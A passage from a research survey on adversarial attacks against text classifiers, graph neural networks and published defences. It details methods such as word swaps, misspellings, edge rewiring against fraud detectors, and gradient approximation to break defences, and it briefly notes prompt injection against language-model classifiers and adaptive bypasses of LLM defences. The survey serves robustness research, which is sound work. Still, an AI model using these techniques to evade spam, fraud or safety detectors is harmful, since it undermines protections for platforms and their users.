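Attackers can also misspell words, which avoids the search for synonyms. People can usually read "actr" as "actor", but a classifier with a fixed vocabulary may treat it as an unknown word and lose the evidence the original word provided. Classifiers that read individual characters can represent a misspelling as if it were a different word. In the network that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, the internal representation of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was closest to that of "moral". They also cite a 2017 study in which Hossein Hosseini and colleagues drastically changed the scores of Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments, by putting dots or spaces between letters.

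Misspellings rarely change the true label. Crowd workers who sorted news articles by topic had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the versions altered by HotFlip. However, a defender can run a spell checker before the classifier, and too many errors make a message look suspicious.

A paraphrase attack rewrites the whole text, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of the attack. Early versions paraphrased with machine translation systems, whereas newer ones use large language models. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model rewrites a message, another checks that the meaning is still similar, and a third is the classifier under attack. The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and the tasks included spam detection. Many rewrites succeeded without revision. Attackers can also use prompt injection against language-model classifiers by putting instructions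 for the model in the message, but this had limited effect on GPT-4o.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Older transformers like BERT are still the usual targets, and attacks on them now need far fewer queries. Fewer queries help the attacker because an operator may notice an account that sends hundreds of similar messages. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip reuses nothing from one text when attacking the next. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, address this by preparing a dictionary of substitutions that mislead the classifier, such as "brainy" for "brilliant". They take the 200 most frequent content words in IMDB reviews, attack 100 reviews containing each word, and record which swaps flip the label. To attack a new review, they apply the highest-scoring swaps first, then undo any unnecessary ones.

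They compared this with eight earlier attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier. The table shows five of the nine.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.3% | 3.0% | 805 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.6% | 4.2% | 787 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |
| SememePSO (swarm search) | 100% | 8.1% | 104,624 |
| Dictionary | 99.7% | 5.4% | 27 |

The 27 queries exclude the work of building the dictionary. An attacker can do that work on a similar model, where the operator can't see it, and then needs about 30 queries per review to succeed 99.3% of the time.

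*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) returned to genetic search. Its attack, GAversary, looks for replacement words that fit the four words on either side, but they don't have to be synonyms or the same part of speech. GAversary cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. However, GAversary changed 20.7% of the words and used 133 queries, compared with 13.7% and 63 for BAE. On news topics, BERT still classified 73.2% of articles correctly under GAversary. Singh and colleagues did not ask people to check the results. They acknowledge that all the attacks they tested tend to swap proper nouns, for example replacing Melbourne with another Australian city.

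There is less evidence about newer transformers. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, state that attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time against state-of-the-art transformers. They generated thousands of adversarial examples for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT, using TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a misspelling attack. But they kept only the examples that worked, so their own experiments do not measure a success rate. They also had to simplify BERT-Attack, because BERT splits rare words into pieces and each piece multiplies the number of possible replacements. With 48 candidates for each piece, a word split into four pieces has 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, possible replacements.

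A large language model used as a classifier may return only a label, which leaves the attacker with no score to guide the attack. Some attacks, such as *LBA* (2026), aim to work with labels alone and few queries. Attackers can also create examples on other models and hope that they transfer. Word substitutions have transferred poorly in the past. Jin and colleagues found that other classifiers still labelled 75% to 90% of altered IMDB reviews correctly. *SEP-Attack* (2026) aims to improve transfer, and reached 97.9% success on IMDB reviews against a classifier with a defence called SHIELD. It also used several models together to attack Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also targets GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3.

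All of these language models predate 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool with small edits. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic changes to a text's wording barely affect Jev, a recent model built to make decisions. This result may not apply to sentiment or spam classifiers, since Jev is neither.

### Does the meaning survive?

A high success rate means little if the attack changes what the text says. To check for this, Jin and colleagues asked two judges to assess 100 altered film reviews. The judges gave 92% of them the same sentiment as the originals and rated their similarity to the originals at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

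In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues argued that asking people whether two sentences are similar is too vague, because sentences that differ by only a few words can seem similar but mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that a valid example should average at least 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found new errors in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mixture of original and altered sentences could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

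TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which flipped BERT's prediction from positive to negative. This was counted as a successful attack, but many readers would also call the new wording negative.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. Ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and the success rate against BERT collapsed:

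| Reviews | Meaning score, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the fall in attack success. On the short reviews, removing it raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

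The low figures probably make BERT look safer than it is. Automatic similarity scores are crude, so strict thresholds also reject good paraphrases, and an attack that fails under one set of rules might succeed with a better source of candidates. Preserving the full meaning is also a stricter test than preserving the label. In Enhos and colleagues' study, five English teachers assigned the original sentiment to an average of 95.6 out of 100 altered reviews, but rated the reviews' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and called many of them clunky or unnatural. Clunky prose is a problem for a student trying to get past a plagiarism checker, but not for a spammer whose readers still understand the offer.

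Some examples fail even by the looser standard. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators identified the right sentiment for 90% to 96% of original sentences in three collections of reviews, but for only 79% to 85% of the altered ones. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore proposes a "real" success rate that counts only examples that people judge to have kept their meaning.

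### Reading published figures

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every successful adversarial example keeps its true label. Suppose an attack flips the classifier's answer on 87 of 100 reviews, but people find that 20 of those 87 altered reviews now express the opposite opinion. Only the other 67 are errors, so robust accuracy is at most 33%, not 13%.

An attack can also look better because its constraints are looser. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often, 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. It also needed more than 40 times as many queries. Even the constraints given for a single attack vary between papers. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7,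 while Morris and colleagues and Enhos and colleagues give it as 0.5. On IMDB reviews, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries, but Enhos and colleagues report 14.1% of the words and 107 queries.

These problems also affect the figures reported for defences. A BERT classifier with no defence resisted about 89% of the strict attacks on short film reviews, but only 13% of the original TextFooler attacks. A paper that reports 85% resistance for a defended model has therefore shown an improvement only if it attacks the undefended model under the same constraints. Differences in the attacks may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether retraining on adversarial text helps.

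## How are graph classifiers attacked?

A text classifier usually judges each message separately. Some detectors also use the connections between inputs, such as payments between accounts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) says that companies frequently use graph networks to decide whether their customers are trustworthy. A fraudster can attack such a detector by changing an account's connections without changing the account itself.

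A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a payment network, the nodes might be accounts and the edges payments between them. Each node has features, such as the account's age. In node classification, the classifier labels each node, for example as "fraudulent" or "honest". In graph classification, it labels a whole graph, such as a program's functions and the calls between them. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) describes early attacks on both tasks, but most later research concerns node classification. The usual test data are citation graphs, where the nodes are scientific papers, the features are words from their abstracts and the labels are topics.

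### How a graph neural network works

An adjacency matrix A is a table of a graph's edges, with one row and one column per node. The entry A_uv is 1 if nodes u and v share an edge and 0 if they don't, so adding or deleting an edge means flipping that entry.

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node by passing messages between neighbours. Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by trained weights. After two layers, a node's label depends on all nodes up to two steps away. Using neighbours' information usually improves accuracy because linked nodes tend to have the same label (homophily).

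Most of the attacks below target the graph convolutional network (GCN), whose layers compute

H_next = σ(Â H W)

H holds each node's current numbers, which start as its features. W holds the trained weights, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes Â by linking every node to itself and dividing each entry (u, v) of the adjacency matrix by √(d_u × d_v), where d_u is the number of links u has, including the one to itself. The last layer turns each node's numbers into a probability for each class.

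### Outvoting the neighbours

Suppose a much simpler network gives each account a score, averages it with the scores of the account's neighbours, and flags the account unless the average is negative. A fraudulent account and its three neighbours each score +1, so the average is +1. The fraudster then adds edges to k benign accounts that each score −1:

average = (4 − k) / (4 + k)

Four added edges bring the average to 0, and a fifth brings it to −1/9, so the account passes. If the account had only one neighbour, the average would be (2 − k) / (2 + k), and three added edges would be enough. Accounts with few links are therefore easier to disguise. Deleting an edge to a fraudulent neighbour lowers the total by one, just as adding a benign neighbour does, so the first account still needs five changes if some of them are deletions.

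In a GCN, linking to benign accounts that have few links hides a malicious account better. The GCN divides each neighbour's influence by √(d_u × d_v), where d_u and d_v are the two accounts' link counts, so a benign account with four links has five times the influence of one with 100.

The attacker can change the fraudulent account's average without altering the account or its links. Suppose the network averages twice, and the account's three neighbours have no other links. Linking 13 benign accounts to those neighbours, split as evenly as possible, makes the fraudulent account's final average negative. Linking the fraudulent account directly to four well-connected benign accounts would do the same. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call the first method an influencer attack and the second a direct attack.

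A local attack aims at chosen nodes, while a global attack aims to reduce accuracy across the whole graph. Graph researchers often call these "targeted" and "untargeted", but elsewhere those words describe whether the attacker wants a specific wrong label or any wrong label.

Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate on graphs because researchers often train and test a GNN on the same graph, using every node and edge but only some of the labels for training. An attack on that graph counts as poisoning if they then retrain the network, and as evasion if they keep the old weights.

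### Nettack: one node at a time

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to make a GNN misclassify one chosen node v. The attack may change edges and features, and looks for the altered graph that maximises

ln Z(v, c) − ln Z(v, c_old)

for the best wrong class c. Z(v, c) is the probability that a network trained on the altered graph gives to class c, and c_old is the original class. The number of changed edges plus the number of changed features may not exceed a budget Δ.

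Retraining the network for every possible change would take far too long. Nettack therefore attacks a substitute that leaves out σ, which reduces two GCN layers to Â²XW, where X is the table of features. The attack works as follows:

1. Train the substitute on the original graph.
2. List every edge and feature change that the rules allow.
3. Calculate how much each change would raise the substitute's score for a wrong class over its score for c_old.
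4. Make the best change, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a change to a text, but Nettack calculates the exact effect of a change to a graph on its substitute model. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients are a poor guide on graphs, and sometimes have the wrong sign, because adding or removing an edge is a large step.

They set the budget at the target node's number of edges plus two and retrained a GCN after each attack. The table shows the share of target nodes that the GCN still classified correctly.

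| Graph | No attack | Nettack, direct | Nettack, through five neighbours | Random edges to other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 90% | 1% | 67% | 61% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 88% | 2% | 62% | 60% |
| Political blogs | 93% | 6% | 86% | 36% |

The changes also transferred to DeepWalk, a method that learns from the edges alone, which fell from 82% to 2% on Cora-ML. These 2018 results showed that GNNs were vulnerable, but the attack budget was large enough to delete every edge the target had and still add two new ones. Even random edges did a lot of damage.

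Changing features alone had less effect than changing edges alone, and combining the two worked best. Nettack may add a word to a paper only if that word has appeared often enough alongside the paper's existing words. Without this rule, it added words like "david" to papers on neural networks.

### Metattack: poisoning the training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, wanted to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Their attack, Metattack, looks for the altered graph G′ that maximises the network's loss after training:

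maximise L(θ\*, G′), where θ\* are the weights that training on G′ produces

The budget is a share of the graph's edges, usually 5%, which is about 400 edges on Cora-ML. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the network. Because the other labels are hidden, the attacker first trains a substitute to predict them and uses its predictions in L. Metattack then repeats these steps:

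1. Train the substitute from random weights for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. Work backwards through all 100 steps to calculate how a small change to each entry of A would have changed the final loss. This is the meta-gradient.
3. Multiply the meta-gradient for each pair of nodes by 1 − 2A_uv. This factor is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, since deleting an edge lowers its entry.
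4. Flip the permitted entry with the highest result.

With 5% of edges changed, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on the political blogs. On Citeseer, the GCN then did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

Altered edges did most of their damage when they were present during training. In a test with 25% of Cora-ML's edges altered, a GNN trained on the original graph still had 83% accuracy on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the original. A GNN trained on the altered graph had only 40% accuracy on that graph and 52% on the original.

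About 71% of Metattack's changes added edges between nodes of different classes. That pattern alone doesn't explain the attack's strength, because a baseline that randomly added such edges and deleted edges within classes raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain why the edges Metattack chose were so harmful.

### PGD with fractional edges

PGD needs to take small steps, but an edge is either present or absent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, solved this by temporarily allowing fractions. They give each pair of nodes a number s, where 1 means "flip this entry" and 0 means "leave it", and solve

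minimise Σ f_i(s) subject to Σ s ≤ ε

The budget ε is the number of edges the attacker may change. For each node i, f_i can be the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. A floor on f_i stops the attack from wasting effort on nodes that it has already fooled. The attack has four steps:

1. Let every s take any value from 0 to 1, and move all of them a small step against the gradient.
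2. Clip each s to the range from 0 to 1. If the total would still exceed ε, first subtract the same amount from every s. For example, with a budget of 1, the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.
3. Repeat these two steps, for example 200 times.
4. Treat each s as the probability of flipping that entry, draw 20 random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

Xu, Chen and colleagues built a white-box attack on a network with fixed weights. With 5% of edges changed, it raised a GCN's error on the Cora citation graph from 18.2% to 28.0%, while Metattack raised it to only 22.7%. Testing with Metattack alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least five percentage points. They also built a version that retrains the network during the attack, which raised the retrained network's error to 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for Metattack.

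### New nodes and large graphs

A fraudster may find it easier to open new accounts than to alter existing ones. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes and chooses their features and edges. In the averaging example, five new accounts that each score −1 would hide the fraudulent account just as well as five edges to real customers. The budget then limits how many nodes and edges the attacker can add.

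The attacks described so far were built for small graphs. Cora has 2,708 nodes and therefore about 3.7 million node pairs that the attacker could flip, but a graph with a million nodes has about 500 billion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) notes that Nettack is too slow for large graphs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that scale better. SGA attacks only a small subgraph around the target. PR-BCD uses randomised block coordinate descent, which works on only a random subset of the variables at each step.

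Ngo and colleagues re-tested seven attacks under identical conditions in more than 453,000 experiments. On Cora, the target nodes were ones that a GCN with fixed weights had classified correctly before the attack. When the attacker could change a single edge, the GCN misclassified 32.1% of these nodes under PR-BCD, 29.6% under Nettack and 26.3% under SGA.

They also found that the choice of targets can badly distort results. Nodes with many edges are harder to attack, and Nettack's selection of targets, which many papers copied, may include too few of them. Zügner and colleagues had seen only a small effect from the number of edges. After the attack, a GCN still correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five edges and 5% of those with more than 100. But they had allowed the attack more changes on targets with more edges, which cancelled most of the protection those edges gave.

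### Graphs whose nodes carry text

In many graphs, the nodes contain text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's profile. Older systems turned this text into word counts, while newer ones use a language model to turn it into embeddings. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight such text encoders with three kinds of graph neural network (GNN) and poisoned the training data of all 24 models.

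Language-model features made graph classifiers more robust than simple word features did. When Nettack made five changes per target on PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers, a GCN with simple word features classified 70.9% of the targets correctly, compared with 84.8% for the best GCN with language-model features. Changing the text did less harm than changing edges. For models with simple features, accuracy fell by at most 7.9% in relative terms under text attacks and 15.5% under Metattack with 20% of edges changed. However, the attackers knew nothing about the models, so these results don't show how well language-model features would resist an adaptive attack.

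Attackers can also change a graph's structure and text at once. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) does this by injecting new nodes, without access to the classifier's parameters. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues had a language model edit existing nodes. Their attack, BadGraph, first finds papers that are very unlike the target paper. The language model then deletes the target's edge to its most relevant neighbour, adds an edge to the least related of those papers, and rewrites the target's title around a keyword from that paper. The attack costs about $0.0009 per node.

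The table shows accuracy on Cora for a GCN with language-model embeddings and for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that received the graph as text.

| Change | GCN | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 71.9% |
| Edges only | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Text only | 80.2% | 25.6% |
| Both | 56.0% | 17.0% |

These figures may overstate the number of real errors, because BadGraph prompts for a new title that fits the other paper's category, which may change the true label.

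### What is an unnoticeable change?

People can look at an altered image or read an altered review, but nobody can check a graph with thousands of nodes by eye. Researchers therefore use statistics to decide whether a change would be noticed. Nettack preserves the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. It fits a curve called a power law to the original graph and another to the altered one, then compares them with a single curve fitted to both:

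Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with two curves − log-likelihood with one)

A change is allowed only if Λ stays below about 0.004, meaning that the two curves describe the data hardly any better than one.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that an attacker can pass this kind of test while rewiring the whole graph. Replacing the edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b leaves every node with the same number of edges. Three such swaps could replace the fraudulent account's three fraudulent neighbours with benign ones, which would lower its average from +1 to −0.5 without changing the degree distribution.

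Chen and colleagues instead measure how similar linked papers are. When BadGraph attacked 1,000 papers in a large citation graph, DeepSeek's accuracy on them fell from 64.6% to 22.9%, but the average similarity across all edges only fell from 0.8184 to 0.8182. They take this as evidence that the attack is hard to detect. However, the attack changed only 0.17% of the edges, so no matter what those changes were, the average over the whole graph could barely have moved. A defender who examined the attacked papers individually might still notice odd links, such as a paper on signal separation citing one on type systems in genetic programming.

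### When resisting a change is the mistake

Gosch and colleagues raise the more basic objection that changing enough of a node's edges can change its true label, if those edges help determine its class. A classifier that keeps its old answer would then be wrong, even though a standard test would count it as robust. They call this over-robustness.

The measurement requires knowing a node's true label after the attack, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, and nodes of the same class were about four times as likely to share an edge as nodes of different classes. They could then calculate any node's most likely class exactly, and they treated that class as the true label.

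They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often its most likely class changed. The columns differ in how informative the features are. The best classifier that uses only features is right 68.4%, 92.6% or 99.3% of the time.

| Added edges | Weak features (68.4%) | Strong features (92.6%) | Very strong features (99.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
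| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node had | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node had | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When features are weak, almost every node can change class within the budget used in the original Nettack experiments (last row). Some of the measured robustness is therefore over-robustness. For a GCN on graphs with even weaker features, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. The same graphs also contained genuine adversarial examples, so the objection doesn't mean that GNNs are safe.

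The evidence is indirect because nobody can calculate the most likely class in real graphs. On Cora-ML, half of the papers with a single citation link kept their predicted topic after a weak attack made more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that many of these predictions should have changed.

How far the argument applies depends on what determines the true label. A fraudster's contacts are evidence of fraud, just as a paper's citations are evidence of its topic, but adding five honest contacts doesn't make a fraudster honest. The altered account is therefore still an adversarial example for a fraud detector. The table shows how often the altered graph contains too little evidence to catch it, so that even the best classifier for unaltered graphs would get it wrong.

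Requiring robustness to very large edge changes can also favor classifiers that ignore the edges. Edge changes don't affect a network that uses only features, but its accuracy on the weak-feature graphs could be at most 68.4%, compared with 91.7% for the best classifier that also uses the edges.

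## How often do defences survive an attacker who adapts to them?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers with no defence. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers alone, and most include a test in which the defence holds. Three studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, re-tested 32 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Only two held up about as well as originally reported, and both were forms of adversarial training. All but one of the 32 protected image classifiers, but researchers later ran the same kind of test on seven graph defences.

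### Gradient masking

One common reason why defences look stronger than they are is gradient masking, which stops gradient-based attacks but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the masking follows from the design of the defence, and they describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step like rounding or causes numerical errors.
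- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use on their way back through a very long computation.

Two warning signs came up earlier: an attack that ignores the defence's gradient does better than one that follows it, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes. Athalye and colleagues list both of these and three more:

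- A one-step attack like FGSM succeeds more often than a many-step attack like PGD.
- Random changes within the budget produce adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

A black-box attack exposed the masking in thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. But images altered to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if the white-box attack works properly.

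A defence can also fail without any of these signs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found no clear warning in one detector's published tests, then evaded it completely.

### Designing an adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker first works out which part the defence depends on, and the code often shows this more clearly than the paper. Tramèr and colleagues studied one defence that combined three networks, four scoring terms and repeated random sampling. They found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone cut accuracy below 5%.

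The next task is to get a usable gradient. Many defences clean an image before classifying it, so the defended classifier is f(g(x)), where g is the cleaning step. If g has no useful gradient but changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run g as usual and ignore it when computing the gradient:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the cleaned image g(x)

Suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. It turns both 0.53 and 0.54 into 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. The approximation instead uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded pixel, which shows the attacker which way to move it. If the direction is upwards, three steps of 0.01 take the pixel from 0.53 to 0.56, and g now rounds it to 0.6. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It also works for a blocking step in the middle of a network, if the attacker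 can find a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker uses the substitute only to compute the gradient. Attacks that also used it to compute the classifier's output were much weaker or failed altogether.

If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws:

gradient ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇ₓf(tᵢ(x))

Here t₁ to tₙ are n random versions of the defence's transformation. One defence resized each image at random and padded its edges. The paper that proposed it reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

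The averaging has to happen at every step of the attack. Another random defence blends each image with others before classifying it. Its accuracy was about 57% in the original evaluation, which averaged the finished results of several separate attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

The attacker also needs a loss that tracks success. An attack can minimise its loss perfectly and still fail if a low loss doesn't mean that the image gets past the defence. For example, one detector adds random noise to an image and flags it if the network's scores shift in an unusual way. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, while attacks that seek the smallest change stop so close to the boundary that noise flips the label back. The detector notices both. Tramèr and colleagues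 instead picked a natural image x_t from another class and copied its scores:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes. The altered images then had the confidence of an ordinary picture, and the detector flagged only 17% of them. After the researchers also averaged over the noise, it flagged none. Its authors had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

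Finally, the attacker tests each altered image against the full defence, with the rounding, randomness and any detector restored. The attacker uses approximate gradients just to find candidate images, so an error counts only if it occurs with the full defence.

### Ten detection methods (2017)

By 2017, attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose this approach. They looked for the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen wrong label and get past the detector. A method was of little use if that change was hardly larger than the one needed to fool an unprotected network, or if people still couldn't see it.

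The table shows five of the ten methods. The third column gives the share of adversarial images that each method stopped when the attacker did not know about it. The last column gives the average size (Euclidean length) of the change, first without the method and then with it when the attacker knew everything.

| Method | Images | Stopped, unaware attacker | Change needed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
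| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 80% | no increase |
| Checking whether answers vary under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The 81% detection rate came with a false-positive rate of 28%, which would make the detector useless in practice. The 99% detection rate originally reported was for weaker attacks like FGSM.

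To beat the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single network with one more class, "adversarial". The score of the new class is

(D(x) + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary class)

where D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, the new class scores 12 and wins, so the merged network rejects the image. If D is −0.2, the new class scores 8 and the image passes. An ordinary attack on this merged network has to fool both parts at once, and it succeeded every time.

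The dropout method was harder to beat. It runs the network 30 times with different units switched off and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used a merged network again, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. That result alone would have made the method look fairly robust. They then searched for images that would fool many of these reduced networks at once, and 98% of attempts succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than before but were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this the only method of the ten that they did not completely break.

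One of the other methods seemed to work because of a quirk in MNIST. It relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits that came from the border of the picture, which is almost always black in MNIST but not after an attack. The method detected no such difference on CIFAR-10, and an attacker who leaves the border alone might evade it on MNIST too.

Overall, five methods added no robustness against a fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

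### Nine defences from one conference (2018)

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They kept each paper's threat model and budget, and checked whether accuracy under attack was as high as the paper claimed.

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table compares accuracy under the attacks in the original papers with accuracy under the adaptive attacks.

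| Defence | Form of masking | Authors' attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Discarding and rebuilding parts of the image | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 16% | 15% |

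The partially broken defence, Defense-GAN, redraws each digit with an image generator before classifying it. The attack got past it 45% of the time. One of the six defences that broke completely was a method for detecting adversarial examples. Its developers had not intended it as a defence, but they had argued that it was hard to evade.

The other defence that survived was adversarial training with PGD, which still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel could change by 0.031. Adding a second defence could make the network less robust. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

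The 2018 attack techniques still work on similar defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two simple ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see on shopping pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but 8.3% against one who used BPDA. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker averaged over the noise.

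### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests (2020)

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy substantially below the published figure, even if not to zero.

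Tramèr and colleagues successfully attacked all thirteen defences, including three that combined several models. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than an undefended classifier. The attacks needed no new techniques. They say that researchers often tested a defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

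One defence masks gradients on purpose by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero, which makes the scores jump when the input changes even slightly. The paper that proposed it reported 13.1% accuracy under attack, or 50.0% in combination with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points near the image, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively. Adding the defence had therefore destroyed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

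Sometimes the published result was itself a reason for doubt. Another defence reportedly kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, but changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. An adaptive attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to cause a misclassification, about the same as for an undefended network.

The speech-recognition defence compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. The paper that proposed it tested it with an attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise, which suggested that the attack was faulty. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues always succeeded and needed only slightly more noise than without the defence (46 units instead of 41, on a scale of 65,536).

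*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also bypassed the twelve published language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in October 2025.

### AutoAttack and the limits of a standard test

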